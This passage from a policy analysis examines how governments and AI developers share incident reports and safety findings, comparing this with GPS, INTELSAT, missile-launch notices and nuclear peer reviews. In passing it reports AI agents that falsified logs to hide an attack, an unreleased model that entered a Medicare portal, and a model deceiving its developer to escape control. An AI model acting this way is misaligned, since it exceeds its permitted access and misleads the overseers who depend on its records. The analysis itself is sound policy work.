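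### From promise to duty

Legislators in Europe and two American states have decided not to leave incident reports entirely to the companies.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious cyber breaches involving the model | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
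| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

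These laws set deadlines, which the voluntary promises lacked, and developers that ignore them can be fined. California's law was in force at the time of the Medicare breach, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report it, because nobody died or was injured. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is less clear whether the law required a report of the Hugging Face attack, because the agents falsified logs to hide what they had done.

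The European duty applies to models that a developer has put on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It is debatable whether the duty covers an unreleased model like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

Sharing these reports across borders is even harder. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, but the law does not provide for it to warn a foreign government. EU authorities may exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with it. An affected country could therefore know nothing about an incident that was promptly reported in California or the EU. Congress could also override both American state laws with a federal law.

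Australia is planning a rule that would directly address the Medicare problem. According to ASPI, the government wants developers to report incidents involving rogue agents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome mandatory reporting. The government had hoped to introduce legislation before the end of 2026, but by late November Information Age described dedicated AI safety legislation as a matter for 2027.

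The hardest choice in drafting such a rule is how much a company must know before it reports. The Forum argues that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause by then. But according to Kwon's evidence, OpenAI wanted more facts first, which delayed its report to Australia by about four weeks. Regulators can address both concerns with a brief first notice followed by a fuller report, as in the EU's code.

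### Evaluators inside the companies

Under all these reporting systems, outsiders learn only what the company has noticed and then chosen or been forced to share. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September.

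Within weeks, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic already ran a joint business group with Accenture and said it would pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By mid-October Anthropic had also given employee-level access to METR, a research non-profit with a stronger claim to independence. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* expected METR's six-person team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the company's internal documents.

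OpenAI took nine weeks to sign its agreements, which fall short of what Altman had promised. On 16 November it reached terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors will get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that this is not employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

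The publication terms are probably the most encouraging part. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public report. Under the November terms, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The terms on staff interviews are weaker. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that refusal.

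Outside evaluators also learn little if employees are afraid to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

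Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI, so it is unlikely to have findings before spring 2027. OpenAI could then decline to renew the arrangement without violating it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, did not sign. Each signatory agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge.

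The accord mainly covers control inside each company and promises outsiders very little information. The auditors report to the board committee, not to the government or the public. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits. Evaluators are also cautious about what their tests can establish. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the settings in which it was tested.

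Trump called the AI accord he signed with industry leaders "morally binding" and rejected new federal rules. But the accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. In December officials met the signatories and announced some, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance. The public can check whether a company has announced an auditor by New Year, but won't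 know what the auditor was allowed to see unless the company and auditor publish the terms, as Apollo did.

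## How leaks end sharing, and what can be shared safely

Once a government shares a warning or test result with another, it has to rely on the other's security as well as its own. Leaks can happen in three ways. A spy inside the partner's programme may pass the material on, as Alan Nunn May and Klaus Fuchs did with atomic secrets. An outsider may steal it from the partner, nowadays usually by hacking. Or the public may find out about a secret sharing agreement, even if the material itself stays safe.

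The repeated game helps to show what each of these does to a sharing pledge. Suppose each state gains b a year from its partner's information, and sharing its own costs it k. If the only cost is the risk of a leak, k is the yearly chance of a leak, p, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. When both states share, each gains b − k, which is c in the game. A state that withholds gets its partner's information without running the risk, so d is simply b. The condition for sharing to hold becomes:

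δ(1 − h) ≥ k / b

As before, δ is the weight a government puts on next year, and h is the yearly chance that a successor ends the arrangement. Suppose δ is 0.9, b is 10 and L is 100. If p is 4%, then k is 4, and sharing lasts only if h is at most about 56%. If a scandal convinces the sharer that p is 8%, h can be at most about 11%. If p is above 9%, sharing fails even if no successor would end it.

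### Three kinds of leak

A spy scandal raises p, the estimated probability of a leak, and the partner cannot easily bring it down again. Catching one spy shows that the partner's vetting failed, but not how many other spies it missed. The scandal also gives domestic opponents of sharing a named culprit and perhaps a trial, which are easier to explain to voters than a probability. There is little point in withholding from the partner what the spy took, because the rival already has it, so the scandal is a better reason to be careful with newer material.

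Sharing can survive a hack because the hacked partner can often fix the weakness. In 2016 a hacker took about 30 gigabytes of data from a small Australian defence subcontractor, including restricted information on the American F-35 fighter. The United States went on delivering F-35s to Australia, which could improve its subcontractors' security. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, although there had been no known leak. Turkey had bought a Russian air-defence system, and American officials feared that the system would collect data on the aircraft for Russia. Turkey would not give up the system, so the risk would have continued for as long as the sharing did.

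Publicity about an agreement leaves p and L roughly unchanged, but it can raise h, because opponents have to know about an agreement to campaign against it. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed how closely Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, worked with the US National Security Agency (NSA). Two years later, Germans learned that the BND had been searching its intercepts for terms supplied by the Americans, some of them aimed at European governments and companies. The data was no less safe to share than before, but the German government could no longer share it quietly. In May 2015 the BND stopped passing on internet data from its station at Bad Aibling because the NSA would not justify each search term. It resumed some months later, after the Americans had begun to give reasons.

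### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that alleging government awareness is a weaker charge than alleging government direction.

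This case does not quite fit any of the three kinds of leak, because the United States had not shared the models with a partner. It most resembles theft by an outsider, since the companies allegedly reached the models through ordinary commercial services. The agencies describe a grey market in "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests on and hide where they came from. The companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and used software that switched to another route if a model's developer blocked one.

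The advisory alleges that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which the US government briefly barred foreigners from using in June.

It is less convincing as proof. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills, but no account records or logs that an outsider could check. Some of the dates also conflict. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. Later versions of V3 might explain why GPT-5 is included, but they would not explain the stated dates.

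According to Lawfare, Anthropic had already said in February that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google had reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Both companies would gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors, but they also hold the records of how their models were used.

China called the accusation groundless. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance. In the same reply, she said the two countries should strengthen their cooperation. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

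Even if the companies did what the agencies allege, it may matter less than the advisory suggests. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reports that some people, including OpenAI executive Dean Ball, think distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but is not the main reason for their recent advances. Some lawyers also doubt that distillation by itself is theft, because a model's answers are unlikely to count as intellectual property, though the use of fraudulent accounts is easier to condemn.

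### What happened to the safety talks

The two governments kept talking about safety despite the accusation. Twelve days later Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told reporters that the AI dialogue had been established and that the United States had proposed an alert system, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but the Beijing summit that led to the dialogue still went ahead in May. Bessent was leading the talks even though he had threatened Chinese companies in July with sanctions over distillation.

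The two governments had little exchange to reduce, though. They had announced meetings and a channel, but neither had publicly shown that it had given the other a test result or a warning. They had first agreed to establish a channel, but by November they agreed only to explore one. Distrust over distillation might explain the change, but there is no public evidence that it does. The accusation may also lead American officials who believe that Chinese laboratories copy whatever they can reach to describe methods in less detail at the next meeting, which outsiders would not notice.

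The signs of pressure on access to technology are clearer. The agencies advised developers to check customers' identities more strictly and to send suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This could also hurt safety research. An independent tester unknown to the developer may look much like a distiller, since both send large numbers of automated questions, and answers from a weaker model would spoil the test. The chip restrictions of 16 November also cut Chinese access to American technology, but they concern computing power, and other disputes are enough to explain them.

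Washington seems to be trying to keep its technology from China while exchanging warnings with it about accidents. These aims may be hard to keep separate. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model would count as an incident under the new arrangement. If it did, the United States could use the warning channel to complain about distillation, making it another place to argue about theft.

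### What the British and American institutes could share

Governments can limit the harm from leaks by choosing carefully what they share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes how the two AI safety institutes could decide what to give the wider network of national institutes. For any information that might be useful to the others, they would ask whether it includes a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security. If the answer to both questions is no, they would share it by default. If either answer is yes, they would withhold it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a single trusted ally. They would judge less certain cases individually.

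A definition of an AI incident is easy to share because it contains no secrets, and sharing it helps other countries report incidents in the same terms. Institutes should decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods. Sharing them would let more institutes run good tests, but a method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could also help someone misuse them. Institutes should generally withhold test results for an unreleased model, because a leak could help the developer's competitors and make the developer less willing to cooperate.

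Once the developer has released the model, Thurnherr moves the same results into the case-by-case group. By then they are safer to share but less useful.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. In the ten-member network, the United States would be sharing with nine others. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. This is a good reason to treat a single ally differently from the network, as the British and American institutes did when they tested unreleased models together in 2024.

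A leak could also cut off the institutes' supply of information, which depends on developers' goodwill. A company whose secrets leaked through a foreign institute might stop sharing them with the institute in its own country. Thurnherr notes that this risk would matter less if governments could compel companies to share.

The framework does not suit incident warnings well. Thurnherr would withhold detailed reports of cyber attacks on leading AI developers because they could show a thief how to steal a model, but an ally might especially want to hear about such an attack. Thurnherr allows that less detailed reports might be acceptable.

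The tools and testing guidance that the network's members shared in July 2026 fit the framework, because Thurnherr would share both by default. But the members may have chosen them because they are also among the easiest things to share, rather than from fear of leaks.

### What rivals could work on together

Allies can expect one another to make some effort to protect a secret, but a rival may want to use it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks at joint technical work between countries such as the United States and China. Thurnherr co-wrote it, so the two papers are not fully independent.

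They consider four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Example | Main reasons for the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used for training | It mostly confirms claims that a developer has already made, so it teaches a rival little about building better models. Inspectors might still see sensitive equipment. |
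| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | The two sides write down what both already know, without access to each other's systems. Each may push for rules that suit its own industry. |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety research | A partner could use the same computers to build harmful systems, or tamper with them. |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can attack computer networks | Techniques for finding a model's best performance can also improve it, and the tests may draw on security secrets. |

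Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. One difficulty with evaluations is that a rival could learn a technique from a joint test and use it straight away. In their example, testers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their products.

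The ranking has exceptions. Rivals could test models for biased or false answers without revealing much, and a general software framework such as AISI's Inspect probably exposes nothing sensitive. Where a proposal ranks also depends on its details. Bessent expected to exchange testing practices with China. That would be work on protocols if the officials discuss when to test and who should do it, but closer to work on evaluations if they share the tests themselves.

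Bucknall and colleagues ranked the areas by reasoning about each one and did not measure how often joint work had led to leaks. They also did not try to compare the benefits, so a government that followed the ranking alone might choose the subjects on which it had least to learn.

### A warning without the method

Suppose AISI finds a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, so that the model helps ordinary users break into computer networks. The full report contains the exact prompts, which anyone who obtained it could use. AISI can give that report to the developer, which needs it to fix the flaw, and send other governments a shorter warning.

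The warning could include the affected model and versions, the kind of harm the bypass makes possible, a severity rating, whether anyone is already using the bypass, and a date for the fix. It would leave out the prompts and how they work. It could also carry a label restricting who else may see it. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, TLP:RED limits a document to the individuals who receive it, while TLP:CLEAR, the label on the American advisory on distillation, lets recipients share it freely. Recipients can ignore a label, so a short warning is safer than a full report with a strict label.

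A government that received the warning could watch for unusual use of the model, keep it out of hospitals for a few days, or ask the developer for help. But it could not reproduce the bypass, so it could not confirm that the flaw exists or that the fix works. It also could not test its own country's models for the same weakness, although a bypass that works on one model sometimes works on others.

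A foreign government that received a short warning would also have to trust AISI's severity rating, and well-informed people can disagree about severity. The US government and Anthropic apparently disagreed in June about how serious the Fable 5 bypass was, and both knew far more about it than a foreign government would learn from such a warning.

Whether the receiver acts on a warning depends on how much it believes the sender and how much it would lose by acting. If q is the chance that the warning is right, H is the harm that a response would prevent and C is the loss from responding, the receiver should respond if qH is greater than C. Suppose H is 100, and C is 2 for extra monitoring and 30 for switching the model off. Monitoring is then worthwhile if q is above 2%, but switching the model off is worthwhile only if q is above 30%. A government that gave a rival's unsupported warning a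 10% chance of being right would monitor the model and leave it running.

The planned channel between the United States and China would not help with this because, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out, it has no means of verification. China might also struggle to investigate a warning itself. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, many of China's best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models.

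The sender could reveal the method after the developer has fixed the flaw. The receiver could then check the earlier warning, and a few accurate warnings would give it reason to believe the next one. This works less well for models with published weights, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. The method might stay dangerous for as long as anyone uses those copies.

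Information that is safe to share is therefore easier to keep sharing, but it may be less useful. Suppose that in the repeated game, general guidance on testing has a b of 2 and a k of 0.1, while full reports on bypasses have a b of 10 and a k of 6. Exchanging the reports is worth 4 a year to each side, about twice as much as exchanging the guidance. But with δ still at 0.9, the exchange of reports fails once h passes 33%, while the exchange of guidance lasts until h reaches about 94%. Two allies with stable politics and good security would do better to exchange the full reports. Two rivals who expect the arrangement to end soon may be able to exchange only the guidance. They could put it in a separate agreement so that a leak of more sensitive information does not end that exchange too.

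## Sharing arrangements that lasted

Some arrangements to share military or commercially valuable technology have lasted for decades, although harmless information is the easiest to keep sharing. The United States lets anyone in the world use GPS, a military navigation system. From 1964 to 2001, a group of countries that grew to more than 140 jointly owned the Intelsat satellite network. Russia and the United States still warn each other before they test their longest-range missiles. Nuclear power companies inspect one another's plants.

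### GPS

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Fifteen days later the Reagan administration announced that civilian aircraft could use the Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of military satellites, once it was ready. Its designers had already planned a civilian signal, so the announcement mainly made that plan a public promise.

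A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. The receiver sends nothing back, so the satellites' operators don't know who is using them and cannot cut off one user of the open signal while still serving someone nearby.

The armed forces kept a more accurate GPS signal for themselves. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) describes a Precise Positioning Service for authorised users who could decrypt its signal. Early tests had shown that the open signal was much more accurate than its designers expected, so the Defense Department deliberately made it worse, mainly by adding small errors to the satellites' clock signals. The department called this Selective Availability. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a timing error of 100 billionths of a second puts the measured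 distance to a satellite out by 30 metres.

Adding errors to the civilian GPS signal did not work very well. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the American forces had too few military receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones, so they had to switch the errors off. Civilians also got round the errors by using stations that knew their own position, measured the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations, so one part of the government was paying to correct errors that another part had added.

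Meanwhile the promise to civilians became firmer. In 1994 the United States told the International Civil Aviation Organization that it would provide the open signal free of charge for the foreseeable future and give at least six years' notice before ending it. In 1997 Congress passed a statute requiring the defence secretary to keep the civilian service running continuously and worldwide, without direct fees. By then, 14 years after Reagan's offer, the service had many American users who wanted it protected.

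President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said that civilians would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately. The official forecast in *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* was a smaller improvement, from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports a horizontal error of only 2.8 metres, but this was for one receiver in the first few hours, whereas the forecast was for civilian users in general.

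A later president could still have turned the errors back on by sending a command to the satellites. On 18 September 2007 the government announced that it would buy the next generation, GPS III, without the ability to add them. The Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites* says this made the decision of 2000 permanent. The change had no effect until the first GPS III satellite launched in December 2018, and older satellites stayed in service alongside it. Eventually, though, a government that wanted to break the promise would need to design and launch new satellites, a protection that few promises of any kind have had.

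The United States could still switch off the open signal everywhere or jam it in one region. Jamming would be a realistic choice in a war, but a general shutdown would be extremely expensive. Mobile networks, banks and power companies set their clocks by GPS, and a 2019 study for NIST estimated that losing it would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day. Because Americans use the same signal, a president cannot cut off foreigners everywhere without cutting off voters too. Foreign users of Fable 5 had similar protection in June 2026, but that protection would be much easier to remove.

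The European Union still built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on GPS, which the US military controls. Russia and China also have their own systems. Many phones now use several systems at once, so their owners would hardly notice if one system failed, and the United States would gain less by withholding GPS.

### INTELSAT

In 1964 a group of mostly Western governments founded INTELSAT to build and run satellites that would carry telephone calls and television between continents. Its members owned part of the system and could vote on how to run it, unlike users of GPS.

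Each government named a telecommunications body to pay its share of the costs and cast its votes. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier. It started with 61% of the investment and the votes, and it also managed the satellites. Under the interim agreements, countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% between them. Even if they took all of it, Comsat would keep 83% of its original share:

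0.83 × 61% ≈ 50.6%

Comsat could never lose its majority, but on important matters a proposal needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat's own votes. Comsat could therefore block any proposal, but it needed some foreign support to pass an important one.

European governments resented this but accepted it because the United States was years ahead in communications satellites and had the rockets to launch them, and because the terms were temporary. The founders had agreed to negotiate permanent arrangements within a few years, when the Europeans could expect to be in a stronger position.

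The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped any member's vote on the governing board at 40% and gave every government one vote in a separate assembly. Comsat gradually handed management over to an international staff. The agreements also tied ownership to use. If a country's telephone company accounted for 5% of the traffic, it owned 5% of INTELSAT, supplied 5% of the capital and received 5% of the returns. INTELSAT regularly recalculated the shares, so a country that used the satellites more gained votes without demanding a new agreement. By the late 1990s, Comsat's share had fallen to about a fifth.

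This dealt with one of the most common reasons for abandoning a promise, a change in who is ahead. Members did not have to choose between keeping an outdated agreement and leaving.

Members also had rights to technology. When INTELSAT paid a contractor to develop something, the contractor usually kept the patent, but INTELSAT could let its members use the invention free of charge for work on the shared system. Members could use it for other purposes on fair terms. British and American engineers taught others how to run Earth stations, the ground installations that send and receive signals. At first they mostly gave lectures, which frustrated station managers who had questions about their own equipment. The training became more interactive as the technology grew more complicated, and new satellites in 1979 and 1980 required operators to alter their antennas. By then, even the Soviet Union,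 Cuba and Romania had stations that worked with INTELSAT.

Joint ownership gave INTELSAT's members a say over the satellites they had paid for, but not over the technology they needed to replace them. The United States did not share its rockets, because a rocket that can put a satellite in orbit is much like one that can carry a warhead to another continent. Until 1983, every INTELSAT satellite was launched from Florida. When France and Germany asked for help launching their own communications satellite, Symphonie, the Americans agreed only on condition that it did not compete commercially with INTELSAT, and it was launched on those terms in 1974. The French took this as proof that they needed their own launcher, and the European rocket Ariane first carried an INTELSAT satellite in October 1983.

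INTELSAT lost its special position when private satellite companies and optical-fibre cables began to compete with it in the 1980s. Competitors complained about its privileges, and many members were turning from state monopolies into ordinary companies. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law that would restrict INTELSAT's business in America unless it privatised. In July 2001 INTELSAT transferred its satellites to a commercial company, in which its members received shares. A small intergovernmental body remained to check that the company kept serving poorer countries. The Luxembourg company SES bought Intelsat in 2025.

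Customers could still use INTELSAT's satellites after 2001, so in that sense the sharing lasted, but the members' collective control ended. The owners gave up that control fairly willingly once they could buy the same service elsewhere, which is relevant to anyone who wants to use INTELSAT as a model for an AI body.

### Warnings of missile launches

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital that could exchange messages at any hour. The centers' first links ran through an INTELSAT satellite and a Soviet one.

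The two governments soon agreed to send more through the centres. Under the *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988), each side must give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental missile or a long-range submarine-launched missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. It is valid for four days from the planned date, and the sender does not have to report a delay within that period or a cancellation.

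The agreement requires very little else. For a submarine launch, the sender may name only a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which hides the submarine's position. The sender also decides how large an impact area to declare. The notice doesn't have to give the missile's type or the test's purpose, and no inspectors are involved.

Negotiators had drafted similar language for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), a far more ambitious agreement to cut nuclear weapons. In mid-May 1988 the United States proposed moving the notifications from START into a separate agreement, according to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). The two foreign ministers signed that agreement at the end of the month. START was not finished until 1991, and it expired in 2009.

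*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports no known disruption to the 1988 notifications. They therefore continued through the collapse of the Soviet Union, the end of several arms treaties and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The information exchange under New START, the treaty that replaced START, broke down before the treaty expired. The United States and Russia regularly told each other how many long-range weapons they had and where they were, and inspectors visited bases to check. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, although he promised to respect the limits on weapons. He said Russia could not allow American inspections while the United States and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times'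 *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The United States responded over the next few months by withholding its own data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after President Trump declined to commit to an extension.

The 1988 agreement lasted longer than New START, despite its weaker legal form. It was an executive agreement that took effect on the day it was signed, whereas New START had the Senate's consent.

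The kind of information the two sides exchanged is a better explanation. A list of missile bases, confirmed by inspectors, could help an enemy attack them. Advance notice of a missile test from a known range to an empty stretch of ocean is of little use to an attacker, and it protects both sides, since neither wants a test mistaken for the start of a war. If sending a notice leaves the sender better off even when it gets nothing back, then k, the loss from sharing in the repeated game, is negative, and sharing continues however likely a hostile successor is.

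This cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia has stopped sending much the same information elsewhere. In 2004 it began notifying the members of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on missiles among well over 100 countries, but it suspended these notices in 2008. Alberque and colleagues note that one of its complaints was that the United States was not complying. The United States started sending notices under the code in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume. Russia could protest at little risk because the United States was already getting notices of its long-range launches through the 1988 agreement.

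The two countries also signed a memorandum in December 2000 that would have covered satellite launches and many more missiles, and required a report after each launch. It never came into operation because Russia refused to implement it while the United States and NATO went ahead with missile defences in Europe. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last better than broad and intrusive ones.

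Nobody outside the two governments can check the notices. In May 2026, Alberque and colleagues noted that neither side had accused the other of stopping, and inferred that both were still complying. Better evidence came in August, after the United States and 40 other countries called on all governments to give at least 24 hours' notice of missile and space launches. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal but said that Russia already sends the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, but this was an official statement that the United States could easily have contradicted, and there is no sign that it did.

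New START has no successor. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has a notification agreement with Russia but has resisted one with the United States, partly because it worries about what the Americans could learn. It did warn the United States and some other countries before it fired a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024.

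The case is somewhat encouraging for the planned channel between the United States and China for AI incidents, but incident warnings would be harder to send than launch notices. A government can announce a planned launch a day in advance, whereas it would have to report an incident quickly and admit that something went wrong. Its own safety would be a strong reason to send a warning mainly if the other side might otherwise mistake the incident for an attack.

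### Reviews of nuclear power plants

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was of a type that Soviet specialists already knew was dangerous. An accident at a Leningrad plant in 1975 had revealed some of the design's weaknesses. In 1983, tests in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which are meant to shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Nobody had properly explained this to the operators at Chernobyl.

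Companies that run nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989 to learn from one another's mistakes. Nearly every company with a commercial nuclear power plant belongs to it. Members report unusual events, and WANO circulates the lessons.

WANO also organises peer reviews. A team of specialists, mostly from other companies, spends two or three weeks at a plant, watching people work and asking them questions. The team compares its findings with WANO's standards and writes a report for the managers on the plant's strengths and weaknesses. Another team visits later to check whether the managers have fixed the problems.

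The reports are confidential. A manager who expects to read about his plant's failings in a newspaper has good reason to hide them from the visitors. Confidentiality also lets companies from unfriendly countries review each other without giving their governments material for propaganda.

Both sides benefit from a visit, because the reviewers take useful ideas home. The companies also have an unusually strong interest in one another's safety, because an accident at a foreign plant seldom brings them customers and may lead to the closure of their own plants. Germany shut eight reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. AI companies have more mixed incentives, since a rival's accident could bring them new customers as well as stricter regulation.

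The confidentiality that allows this frankness also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out what the reviewers thought of it, or whether the managers ignored them. They therefore cannot press the company to fix problems the reviewers found. Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records for years, and it had belonged to WANO for much of that time. The peer reviews did not prevent the 2011 accident either. They had focused on how people operated plants, and paid less attention to whether the design could withstand something like a large tsunami. After the accident, WANO widened its reviews to cover design and emergency planning, and decided to hold them more often.

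It is also hard to tell how much good the reviews do. Nuclear plants became more reliable in the 1990s, but regulators were also making demands, and outsiders cannot compare what the reviewers recommended with what the plants did. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs similar reviews when a government invites it and normally releases the reports after 90 days unless that government objects. So reviews can be frank even with some publicity, although a government that expects an embarrassing report may not invite the agency.

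### What the cases have in common

| | GPS | INTELSAT | Launch notifications | WANO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of what is shared | Low for the open signal | Moderate, with rockets left out | Low | Moderate, and often embarrassing |
| What the sharer gets back | No direct return, but a market for American products | Ownership and votes in proportion to use | The same information from the other side | Reviews and lessons from other companies |
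| Cost of leaving | Very high, and partly borne at home | High until competitors appeared | A greater risk that someone mistakes a test for an attack | Isolation from the rest of the industry |
| Legal basis | American statute since 1997 | Agreements between governments and between operators | Executive agreement, with 12 months' notice to end it | Membership of a private association |
| Number of users | Billions | More than 140 member countries by 2001 | Two | Nearly all nuclear power companies |

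The arrangements have no common legal form, and WANO has lasted since 1989 without any treaty or statute requiring it. They did not all depend on reciprocity, since most GPS users give the United States nothing in return. The number of users ranges from two to billions. Having many users protects GPS because a shutdown would harm so many people, but it would have made peer reviews much harder to keep confidential.

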